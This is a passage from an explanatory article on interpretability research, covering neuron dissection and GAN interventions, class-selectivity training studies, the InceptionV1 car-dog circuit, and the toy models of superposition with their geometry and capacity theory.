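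The other 492 neurons may still contain information about ski resorts, despite the near-chance result. Removing 20 neurons lowers the score that the existing weights compute, so the network stops recognizing the class. A new classifier trained on the remaining neurons might still recognize it, as the read-out experiments suggest. Bau and colleagues did not test this.

They did find that the most readable neurons were important to more classes than the less readable ones, contrary to the suspicion that readable neurons are unimportant. One neuron also detected airplanes well by itself, although the training labels named only places, such as "airfield" and "runway". A threshold on its activation separated airplanes from the other objects in ImageNet with 85.6 percent accuracy, where guessing would again give 50.

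### Neurons that draw trees and doors

Removing a neuron can show that a classifier depends on it, but the only effect is a changed label. In a network that generates images, researchers can see what a neuron contributes to the picture. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues first applied dissection to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. They identified neurons whose activity matched particular objects in the output, then changed that activity. They also improved the pictures by removing neurons that caused visible flaws.

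The 2020 study measured the effects of such interventions in a GAN trained on photographs of churches. The researchers chose the 20 neurons in one layer that best matched trees and set their activations to zero. Over 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. The other objects stayed in place, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

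When the researchers forced 20 "door" neurons to a high activation at one position on a building, a door of a suitable size and style often appeared there, especially where there had been a window. Doing the same in the sky or in a tree almost never produced a door. The door neurons therefore cause doors, but whether a door appears also depends on what other neurons represent at that position.

These experiments used groups of 20 neurons, so they do not show that one neuron carries a concept. Removing the tree neurons left nearly half of the tree area in place, so other neurons can produce trees too. Similarly, in a GAN trained on kitchens, the activation of the "window" neuron predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the network often generated large windows while that neuron was inactive.

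### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a neuron from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed such neurons in the first place, because the other weights have developed around it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added the average selectivity index to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

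A negative α penalizes class-selective neurons and a positive α rewards them. The researchers left out the output layer, which has to be selective.

A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet normally reached 51.6 percent accuracy with an average selectivity of 0.35. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6 percent, and at 0.12 accuracy was about the same as in the normal network. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2 percent. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and stronger settings eventually lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25 percent.

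The penalty acts only on neurons, so training could reduce it just by rotating class-selective directions away from the neuron axes. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by finding the linear combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so rotation was not the main explanation for the drop in neuron selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of these combinations changed little, which suggests that the penalty affected directions there less than it affected neurons.

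These results show that a network can classify well without many class-selective neurons. They do not contradict the evidence that an ordinary network depends on the ones it has. The penalty applies to selectivity for classes, so a network trained with it could still have neurons for features that many classes share.

If class-selective neurons are unnecessary, their appearance during training is puzzling. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked them as ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Average selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers. Removing the selective neurons from most of these layers did more damage early in training than later, although removing random neurons was more harmful throughout.

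Penalizing selectivity from the start of training made the final network significantly less accurate, but penalizing it only from the fifth epoch onwards had little effect. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the class-selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network are largely left over from a period when they were useful. They suspect that these neurons first serve as crude shortcuts, because early in training the network behaves almost like a single weighted sum and later layers can pass the neurons' signals straight to the output. They do not know how this helps the rest of training. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high, and removing selective neurons remained more harmful than removing random ones.

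## How did vision research arrive at superposition?

The hypothesis that neurons exhibit superposition took shape in research on the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, March 2020) applied the name to neurons in that network, and Chris Olah had presented the essay's ideas in a 2019 talk. Researchers nevertheless usually credit the idea to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). For example, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) cites the 2022 paper for the hypothesis, even though it studies InceptionV1 itself. Elhage and colleagues, who include Olah, acknowledge that earlier work had proposed superposition. They wrote their paper because they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of it.

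### The car circuit

The 2020 example runs through three consecutive layers of InceptionV1:

1. In layer mixed4b, three neurons respond to car windows, wheels and car bodies.
2. In mixed4c, neuron 447 combines them. This is the car detector described earlier, which looks for windows above wheels.
3. In mixed4d, the researchers found no pure car detector. Instead, neuron 447 feeds several neurons that seem to respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. Their diagram shows three of these, neurons 241, 277 and 417.

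Olah and colleagues used the term "superposition" for a circuit spreading a feature across many neurons, presumably to fit more features into a limited number of neurons.

Such mixing makes the weights hard to interpret. Suppose neuron 447 excites neuron 417, which a researcher knows only as a dog detector. The weight then seems to treat cars as evidence for dogs, when it actually passes the car feature to the next layer. The weight stands for two connections, car to car and car to dog, and only the first makes sense. If each neuron had five meanings, the weight would stand for the 25 connections mentioned earlier.

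The problem would be manageable if researchers knew the direction of each feature. Let u list how strongly each neuron in one layer takes part in a feature, let v do the same for a feature in the next layer, and let W(j, i) be the weight from neuron i to neuron j. The connection between the two features is then

Σ v(j) · W(j, i) · u(i)

summed over all pairs of neurons. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines the weights of a circuit this way when its nodes are directions instead of neurons. But in 2020 the researchers had no general method for finding u and v. They hoped that someone would learn to "unfold" a network into a larger one with pure neurons, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

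### Why mix cars with dogs?

Olah and colleagues inferred from the circuit that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Layer mixed4c already has a neuron for cars alone, so the network can detect cars without also detecting dogs, and it mixes the two only afterwards. They suggested that this mixing saves neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

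A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose that neuron A responds to beagles, neuron B responds to labradors, and a car activates both. The next layer contains three neurons:

beagle = max(0, A − B)

labrador = max(0, B − A)

car = max(0, A + B − 10)

| Photograph | A | B | Beagle | Labrador | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Labrador | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
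| Car | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Beagle and car | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Beagle and labrador | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Two neurons represent three features, and the next layer identifies each one correctly when it appears alone. When a beagle sits beside a car, the car neuron responds twice as strongly as it should. When the two dogs appear together, the next layer detects a car and no dogs. These errors are called interference, and they matter little if such photographs are rare. Hinton and colleagues' 1986 calculation for word units also depended on rarity.

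A footnote in *Zoom In* gives the geometric reason why a layer might have room for extra features. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Two dimensions are too few to benefit much from this. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents red, green and blue as three evenly spaced directions in a plane. Any mixture of two of these colours can be recovered from its position, but equal amounts of all three cancel out, so white and black share the same point. The cosine between any two of the directions is −0.5, where 0 would mean a right angle. Mixed4d has 528 neurons, and a space with that many dimensions can hold 1,056 directions with every cosine between about −0.04 and 0.04.

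The geometry also suggests why a network might spread the car feature over several dog neurons instead of adding it to one. If a feature is spread evenly over k neurons, the cosine between its direction and each neuron's axis is 1/√k. This is 0.71 for the two neurons in the example and 0.2 for 25 neurons, so spreading a feature over more neurons makes it interfere less with what each one mainly detects.

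### How strong was the evidence?

The evidence for superposition was one circuit, described in words and pictures. Olah and colleagues did not report how strongly the mixed4d neurons respond to cars and to dogs, how many neurons share the car feature, or whether later layers recover it. They were more thorough with the curve detectors, for which they gave seven kinds of evidence. They also called the essay's main claims speculative. They thought most neurons are understandable, so they used superposition to explain only the exceptions.

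The circuit supports part of the inference that the mixing is deliberate. Neuron 447 shows that the network can separate cars from dogs, so the mixing is not inevitable, but this does not show that mixing them later saves neurons. Mixed4d has slightly more neurons than the 512 in mixed4c, so it could be short of neurons only if it had more features to represent, and nobody had counted the features. Training might also mix two features simply because mixing them does little harm.

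The meaning of "superposition" has also shifted. Elhage and colleagues use it to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature can be spread over several neurons even when the layer doesn't do this, as in the earlier example of rotated axes, where two mixed neurons carried exactly two features. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, likewise note that features may not line up with neurons even when there are fewer features than neurons. The car circuit therefore fits the 2020 description, but it cannot establish superposition in the 2022 sense. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah called superposition "one hypothesis" for why polysemantic neurons exist and said it is hard to study directly in real models.

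### Later checks of the circuit

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justifies singling out three of the many connections into the car detector, and how much of its behaviour those three would preserve. They took 60 neurons in each of five networks, including InceptionV1, removed most of the connections leading to each neuron, and measured how well its activations on 2,000 photographs still correlated with the original ones. Choosing connections by their estimated effect on the neuron preserved its behaviour better than choosing those with the largest weights, so a diagram of the largest weights can leave out connections that matter.

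Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, returned to the car circuit. They scored each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying the first neuron's activation by how sharply the second one changes with it. They averaged the scores over 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. An algorithm then picked five neurons in each of the three layers, adjusting its choices until it had the neurons most strongly connected to each other.

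It found neuron 447 and all three of its inputs, which is good evidence for the first half of the circuit. The researchers also replaced the activations along the circuit's paths with those from a photograph of a banana. This changed the network's output for sports cars more than the same replacement did in a circuit chosen by the size of its weights.

The second half of the circuit looks less certain. Rajaram and colleagues found additional neurons selective for car features in all three layers, including mixed4d, where the 2020 essay reported no pure car detector. The two findings could still be compatible if the new neurons detect only parts or particular types of car, or if they also respond to dogs. Rajaram and colleagues illustrated the neurons with the photographs that activate them most, which can miss other things they respond to, and did not test them on dogs.

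A sparse autoencoder could test the second half more directly, by finding a direction for cars in mixed4d and showing which neurons contribute to it. Bozoukov trained autoencoders on mixed4d and the layers around it to study how features divide between the parallel groups of filters within each layer. Most of the features the paper describes are animals and their parts, and it does not revisit the car circuit.

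### Sparse coding

*Zoom In* cites neither the earlier work that most resembles its idea of superposition nor Net2Vec's argument that a layer has too few channels to give every concept its own. There were personal connections, however. Gabriel Goh, a co-author, had written in 2016 about decomposing a network's vectors, and the acknowledgements thank Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist known for his work on sparse coding.

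In the 1990s Olshausen and David Field modelled how the visual cortex might represent images. They described a small patch of an image, x, as a weighted sum of learned elements:

x ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + ⋯

Sparse coding represents an image patch as a sum of elements φ, such as an edge at a particular position and angle, each multiplied by a weight a for how much of that element the patch contains. The method looks for elements that reproduce the patches accurately while keeping most of the weights close to zero. In 1997, Olshausen and Field used more elements than a patch has dimensions.

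Sparse coding therefore already had more features than dimensions, with only a few active at once. But each feature in the model has its own neuron, so no neuron needs two meanings. The extra features share pixels, whereas those in the car circuit share neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that neuroscientists usually think of neurons as a sparse code for their inputs, while interpretability researchers look for a sparse code hidden in the activity of neurons.

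### Words with several meanings

The earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is work from 2016 by Sanjeev Arora and others on word vectors, also called word embeddings. The proposal was that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ · v(tie, clothing) + α₂ · v(tie, drawn match) + ⋯

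Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to find the components, which they called atoms of discourse. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of "tie", whose most important atoms lie close to words for clothing and for competition records.

This work had the name and much of the geometry of the 2020 idea, but the senses of "tie" are mixed for a different reason. A standard word embedding gives each spelling only one vector. It has no counterpart to neuron 447, which represents cars separately before the next layer mixes them with dogs. The individual axes of a word embedding also have no special status, so researchers did not have to explain why some are readable and others are not.

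Goh's 2016 post extended the approach from words to other kinds of vectors, bringing it closer to the idea that any layer of a network might be a sum of a few features from a large set. But the approach still decomposed whole vectors and did not explain why a particular neuron responds to cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues describe research on embeddings and on polysemantic neurons as parallel lines of work.

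Cheung and colleagues had used "superposition" in another sense in 2019, for storing several complete models in one set of weights so that a network could learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists had long known that one cell can respond to several things. One famous human neuron responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but also, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues note, to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. This neuron is not clearly polysemantic by the definition in *Zoom In*, because the two actresses are closely associated.

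A nearer parallel is mixed selectivity, in which a neuron's response depends on a combination of variables, such as which object an animal sees and which rule it is following. As in superposition, one neuron's response is ambiguous and other neurons resolve the ambiguity. But a common explanation of mixed selectivity is that it adds dimensions to the neural representation. Suppose that one neuron encodes the rule as r and another encodes the object as o, each either 0 or 1, and that the animal should respond only when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of r and o gives the right answer in all four cases. Adding a third neuron that responds only when both are 1 provides the product ro, and the weighted sum r + o − 2ro is then correct in every case. This example uses three neurons for two variables, whereas superposition represents more features than there are neurons.

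Some theories of neural coding do involve this kind of compression. Elhage and colleagues describe a population of neurons that has to represent 16 items, made up of four shapes in four colours. It needs 16 neurons if each item has its own, or eight if each shape and each colour has its own. If each item instead has its own pattern of active and inactive neurons, four are enough, and most of them respond to unrelated items. But this code works only for one item at a time. If a red triangle activates only the first neuron and a blue square only the second, showing both shapes together activates both neurons, which is already the pattern for a third item.

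Elhage and colleagues found that the neuroscience they had read put less emphasis than their own work on how often features occur together. The 2020 explanation of the car circuit already depended on co-occurrence, since it assumed that cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph.

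## What did the toy models of superposition add?

Nobody knows how many features a layer of InceptionV1 represents, so researchers could not tell from its neurons whether it represented more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on made-up data, for which they chose the number of features, how often each one occurred and how much it mattered. The networks stored only the most important features when features were common, but stored more features than they had dimensions when features were rare. This demonstrated superposition in networks whose features were all known, although it does not prove that image classifiers use superposition too.

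### A network that compresses and restores

The toy network receives a list of n numbers, x, and has to reproduce it after squeezing it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Each number in x is the value of one feature. The list stands for the activations of an imagined larger network that has a separate neuron for every feature, such as one for curves and one for floppy ears. The toy network computes

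h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. To read the feature back, the network takes the activation of h along that direction, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and replaces a negative result with zero. Written out for one feature, this is

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term comes from the feature itself, and the sum is the interference from the others. The interference is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but at most m of them can be.

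Training minimizes the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

added up over all features and inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so errors on important features cost more. A classifier that has to tell many breeds of dog apart, for example, might depend heavily on a floppy-ear detector. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. It is often easier to work with p = 1 − S, the share of inputs on which the feature is active.

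### Three features in two dimensions

An example shows why rarity matters. Three equally important features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, like the red, green and blue described earlier. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. In this example, all biases are zero and an active feature always has the value 1.

| Active features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
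|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, because the other two outputs receive −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. When two features are active, it recovers each at half its value, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

If the features occur independently, the probability that two or more are active at once is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The average squared error of this arrangement is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each, drop the third and always guess its average value, p. The average squared error is then p(1 − p).

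| How often each feature is active | Two or more coincide | Error with all three stored | Error with one dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| One third | 26% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

When each of three features is active 1 percent of the time, two or more are active together in only about 3 cases in 10,000, and storing all three gives an error about 65 times smaller than dropping one. When each is active half the time, two or more are active together in half of all cases, and dropping one works better.

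The ReLU is essential. Without it, a single active feature would leave two errors of −0.5. With three rare features, the average error would be about 1.5p, compared with about p for dropping one. Shortening the directions would reduce the error to about p at best, no better than dropping a feature. This follows from a general result that Elhage and colleagues take from earlier work on linear networks. The loss of such a network has one part that falls as it represents more features and another that grows with interference, and representing more features than dimensions never lowers the total loss.

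When only one feature is active, negative interference adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU sets it to zero. Small positive interference need not add much either, because a slightly negative bias pushes it below zero. Interference does harm when several features are active at once, but these inputs contribute less to the loss as features become rarer.

### From a few features to many

The first experiments compressed 20 features into five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A network without a ReLU stored the five most important features at right angles and did not store the rest, much as principal component analysis would. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, starting with less important ones and leaving the most important undisturbed. At the highest sparsity, it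 stored all its features in overlapping directions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

How a network stores five features in two dimensions depends on how often the features are present. When they are common, the network gives each of the two most important ones its own dimension. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, the network stores four of them as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

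To find out when the network switches from one strategy to another, the researchers reduced the problem to two features in a single dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often each was active from always to 1 percent of the time. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The results resemble a phase diagram in physics, with mostly sharp borders between regions. In one region the network ignores the second feature, in another it gives that feature the whole dimension, and in a third it stores both features in opposite directions.

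A rough calculation shows where the borders come from. Suppose again that active features always have the value 1, and let I be the importance of the second feature. Dropping it and guessing its average costs I · p(1 − p). Storing both features in opposite directions works perfectly unless both are active, when they cancel out, so it costs p²(1 + I). Comparing this with the cost of dropping either feature shows that superposition is the best of the three options when

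p / (1 − 2p) < I < (1 − 2p) / p

If two features are each active 1 percent of the time, the network should store both as long as one is between about 0.01 and 98 times as important as the other. At 25 percent the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 2, and at one third it disappears. Superposition therefore depends on both how rare the features are and how similar they are in importance.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found a fourth outcome. When both features are common and important, the network can give them similar directions instead of opposite ones, and so confuse them. He also found that some solutions change gradually, which explains a blurry area in the diagram.

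### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The directions also formed regular shapes in larger networks. In one experiment, 400 equally important features competed for 30 dimensions. The researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In the three-feature example, each feature scores 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, as expected when three features share two dimensions.

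The scores could in principle have taken any value between 0 and 1, but they clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were the most stable, and networks used them over a wide range of sparsity. Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other would arrange themselves on a sphere, with interference between features corresponding to the repulsion. A large network combines many small shapes, each in its own few dimensions at right angles to the others, so a feature interferes only with other features in its own shape.

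*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains why such shapes form. It proves that once the toy model's features use up all the available dimensions, the features must separate into groups called tight frames. The directions in a tight frame are spread so evenly that their total squared length is the same along every line through the space they share. Triangles, pentagons and antiprisms are all tight frames.

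The perfect shapes require features that are equally important, equally common and independent. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed almost "too elegant to be true" and might partly be a quirk of the toy model. When they made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer, the pentagon stretched. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite features, and the network no longer represented the rare one.

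In the toy networks, features that occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, while features that never did tended to get opposite ones. The researchers' examples of features that often appear in the same photograph are fur, ears and eyes, or corners, windows and doors. The toy result seems to fit the car circuit, where the network mixes cars with dogs and not with wheels. But features with opposite directions change a hidden unit's value in opposite ways, whereas a neuron like 4e:55 activates more for both cats and cars. Explaining such neurons therefore requires a different version of the model.

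### Neurons with several features

The hidden layer of the first model has no ReLU, so its axes are not privileged and there is no reason to study them individually. Elhage and colleagues therefore added one:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each hidden unit is now a neuron in the same sense as in a convolutional network, and its row of W shows which features it responds to. The researchers used ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

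| How often each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share features |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| About 20–50% | 3 | 2 neurons share 3 features |
| 15% | 2 | 3 neurons share 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4 neurons share 6 features |
| 5–8% | none | 5 neurons share 8 features |
| 4% or less | none | 5 neurons share all 10 features |

Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can thus exist in the same layer, as they do in InceptionV1. In the second row of the table, two neurons each respond to one feature of their own, and both respond to a third, as in the earlier example where one neuron responded to beagles, another to labradors and both to cars. In the last row, each feature activates a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature, so each neuron responds to four features, and the four can be told apart only by which other neuron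 is active.

This version has a serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. The hidden ReLU does not help copy numbers from input to output, so training bypasses it where possible. If the hidden layer has biases, for example, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons above zero, where the ReLU has no effect.

### Computing with shared neurons

For a fairer test, "Toy Models of Superposition" used a task that needs the ReLU. The features now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had to output the absolute value of each. Two neurons can do this for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had 100 features and 40 neurons, so it could handle only 20 features if they didn't share neurons.

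When the features were active at least 30 percent of the time, every neuron represented one feature. At 10 percent, a few neurons represented more than one. At 3 percent, a small number of neurons were highly polysemantic and represented the less important features, and at 0.1 percent all of them were highly polysemantic. The network could therefore compute with features in superposition as well as store them. This matters for the comparison with image classifiers, whose layers also compute new features from their input.

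Many of the neurons had one feature with a large weight and several with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, while the weaker ones would come from a mixture. Someone who looked only at the top images would think the neuron was monosemantic. This may explain why La Rosa and colleagues later found a high share of mixed labels when they included the weaker activations of vision neurons.

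The researchers worked out how one network limited the damage from sharing. Simplified, a shared neuron computes

h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

and adds ½h to the first output and 2h to the second. If x₂ is −1 and x₁ is zero, then h is ½. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives an error of only 0.25. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is zero, then h is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives an error of 4. Another neuron therefore responds to x₁ and strongly inhibits the second output, which makes the error negative, and the final ReLU removes it. As a result, the network may miss the second feature when both are active, which rarely happens.

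### Dividing up a limited capacity

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice between these strategies as a problem of how to allocate limited capacity. A feature's capacity is the share of a dimension it receives (Dᵢ above). It cannot exceed 1, and the capacities of all features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. The best allocation gives each small increase in capacity to the feature where it reduces the loss most. A very important feature reaches the limit of 1 and has a dimension to itself, while an unimportant one gets nothing. Features in between share dimensions, and a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for each of them.

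Whether any features get only part of a dimension depends on the returns to capacity. If each additional amount of capacity helps a feature less than the last, spreading capacity over several features works better. If the returns increase instead, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing, and there is no superposition.

The researchers calculated the allocation exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. The task is to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + ⋯, with fewer neurons than features. A single neuron can cover two features by computing

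(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

The last term is an error, but it is zero unless both features are active. The best strategy depends on the kurtosis k of the features, which is the average of x⁴ when the features have a variance of 1. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. A feature shares dimensions if its importance v satisfies

2λ / (k − 1) < v < λ

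where λ is a threshold that depends on how many neurons are available. Features above this range get a whole dimension and features below it get none. If k is 3 or less, the range is empty.

If a feature is active with probability p and takes one of two opposite values when active, its kurtosis is 1/p. When features are active 20 percent of the time, those with an importance between half the threshold and the threshold share dimensions. When they are active 1 percent of the time, the lower limit of that range falls to about a fiftieth of the threshold. Sharing stops when p reaches one third, as in the three-feature example, even though the two networks perform different tasks.

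In its replication, Redwood also found that the phase diagram changed considerably with the activation function. The amount of polysemanticity therefore depends on the network's design as well as the features.

### How many features fit?

The mathematics of recovering many numbers from few measurements is older than the toy models. In compressed sensing, one measures a long list of numbers through a smaller number of weighted sums. The original list is normally impossible to recover, but if most of its entries are zero, it often can be recovered. For a list of n numbers of which k are not zero, the number of measurements has to be at least of the order of

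k · log(n / k)

Elhage and colleagues applied this result to their model, where the hidden dimensions are the measurements. The limits it sets on all recovery methods also apply to the toy network, which is a weak method because it has only one weighted sum and one ReLU.

The result also implies that a layer can use the exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions mentioned earlier only if the number of features active at once stays small. If each of n features is active with probability p, the number active at once grows with n. The layer then needs at least on the order of −n · p · log p dimensions, so for a fixed p the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Rarer features still allow a much higher ratio, and lowering p from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the limit on features per dimension by a factor of almost seven.

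Three papers from 2026, including the work on tight frames, gave the toy model a firmer mathematical basis. In another of the three, Ivanitskiy and colleagues asked when the network can identify which features are active, if each feature is either 0 or 1. They proved that, for directions of length 1, a single set of biases works for every combination of up to k active features exactly when each feature meets one condition. Its k largest positive dot products with other directions, plus the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative ones, must add up to less than 1.

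For example, 50 directions can fit into 25 dimensions so that the dot product of any two is 1/7 or −1/7. The network can then identify any three active features, since 3/7 + 2/7 is less than 1, but not every combination of four. By the same criterion, any 11 features could be active at once if they were represented by the 1,056 directions that fit into mixed4d's 528 dimensions with cosines of at most about 0.04.

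In general, the number of simultaneously active features that the network is guaranteed to identify correctly grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, d. If the network only has to succeed on almost all random combinations, it can handle many more, on the order of d / log n, where n is the total number of features. In one example with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, the network correctly identifies six active features, twice the guaranteed number. These theorems show that good weights exist, but not that training finds them.

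Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, compared the lowest possible loss with and without superposition. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as t³, and left out the bias. Without superposition, a network with d dimensions can store d features, which reduces the loss by an amount of order pd, where p is the probability that a feature is active. With superposition and the cube, the reduction is of order pd³ if there are more than d³ features and each is active at most once in d³ inputs. For ten dimensions, that is 100 times as large, apart from constant factors.

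The cube helps because it shrinks small numbers much more than large ones. d³ directions can be arranged so that their dot products are at most about 1/√d. When one feature is active, each of the others receives an error of about 1/√d. Cubing and then squaring this error gives 1/d³, so even the sum over d³ features stays moderate. For more common features, the upper and lower bounds the researchers proved on the loss no longer match, so the best possible loss is unknown.

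### What came from vision research, and what was new

Elhage and colleagues started largely from research on image classifiers. They open by describing an ideal ImageNet classifier in which each neuron responds to one thing, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. They credit earlier studies with finding neurons close to this ideal, such as curve detectors, as well as the polysemantic neurons that led to the superposition hypothesis. Their assumption that features are rare also draws on images, since most positions in a photograph do not contain a horizontal edge, a curve or a dog's head.

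Vision researchers had already proposed that a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that ordinary training does mix features when doing so reduces the loss, and it added conditions that the earlier arguments lacked. The features must also be rare and of roughly similar importance, and the network needs a nonlinearity to remove the interference between them. When features are common, a network short of dimensions drops the less important ones instead of mixing them.

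These conditions lead to predictions that researchers could check in real networks. The most important features should have their own neurons, and rarer features should share neurons more. Superposition should also make networks easier to fool, because an attacker can change the output for one feature by slightly changing many others whose directions overlap with it. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were reluctant to apply this to real networks, because adversarial examples have other convincing explanations.

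The theory also turned the search for a remedy, which in 2020 had been only a hope, into a defined problem. The 2022 paper describes two main approaches, which can also be combined:

- Train networks without superposition. In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations is enough, but it raises the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise regards superposition as a result of permissive architectures that is not inevitable, and lists limits on the number of active neurons as one way to prevent it.
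- Leave the network as it is and find the directions afterwards, by applying sparse coding to a layer's activations instead of to image patches. Each learned element is then the direction of a feature.

The second approach soon had some success on artificial data. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge report that a sparse autoencoder recovered the features built into such data almost exactly, but that their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) present this progression from hypothesis to toy experiment to practical tool as a model for the field.

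### From toy networks to image classifiers

The toy models show what happens if a network has more useful features than dimensions. They cannot show that an image classifier is in this position, because the researchers built the shortage of dimensions into the experiment. The researchers consider it plausible that the number of potentially useful features is enormous, but they did not count the features in any real layer. A classifier also has a different task from the toy network, which is penalized for failing to reproduce a feature. The classifier can discard everything that does not help it choose a label.

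Another assumption is that each feature corresponds to a single direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes this as perhaps its most basic disagreement with the toy model. Ivanov and colleagues accept that features correspond to directions but warn against treating all interference as a side effect of compression. Some features, such as the days of the week, may share dimensions because they are related, and separating them would then lose information about their relationship.

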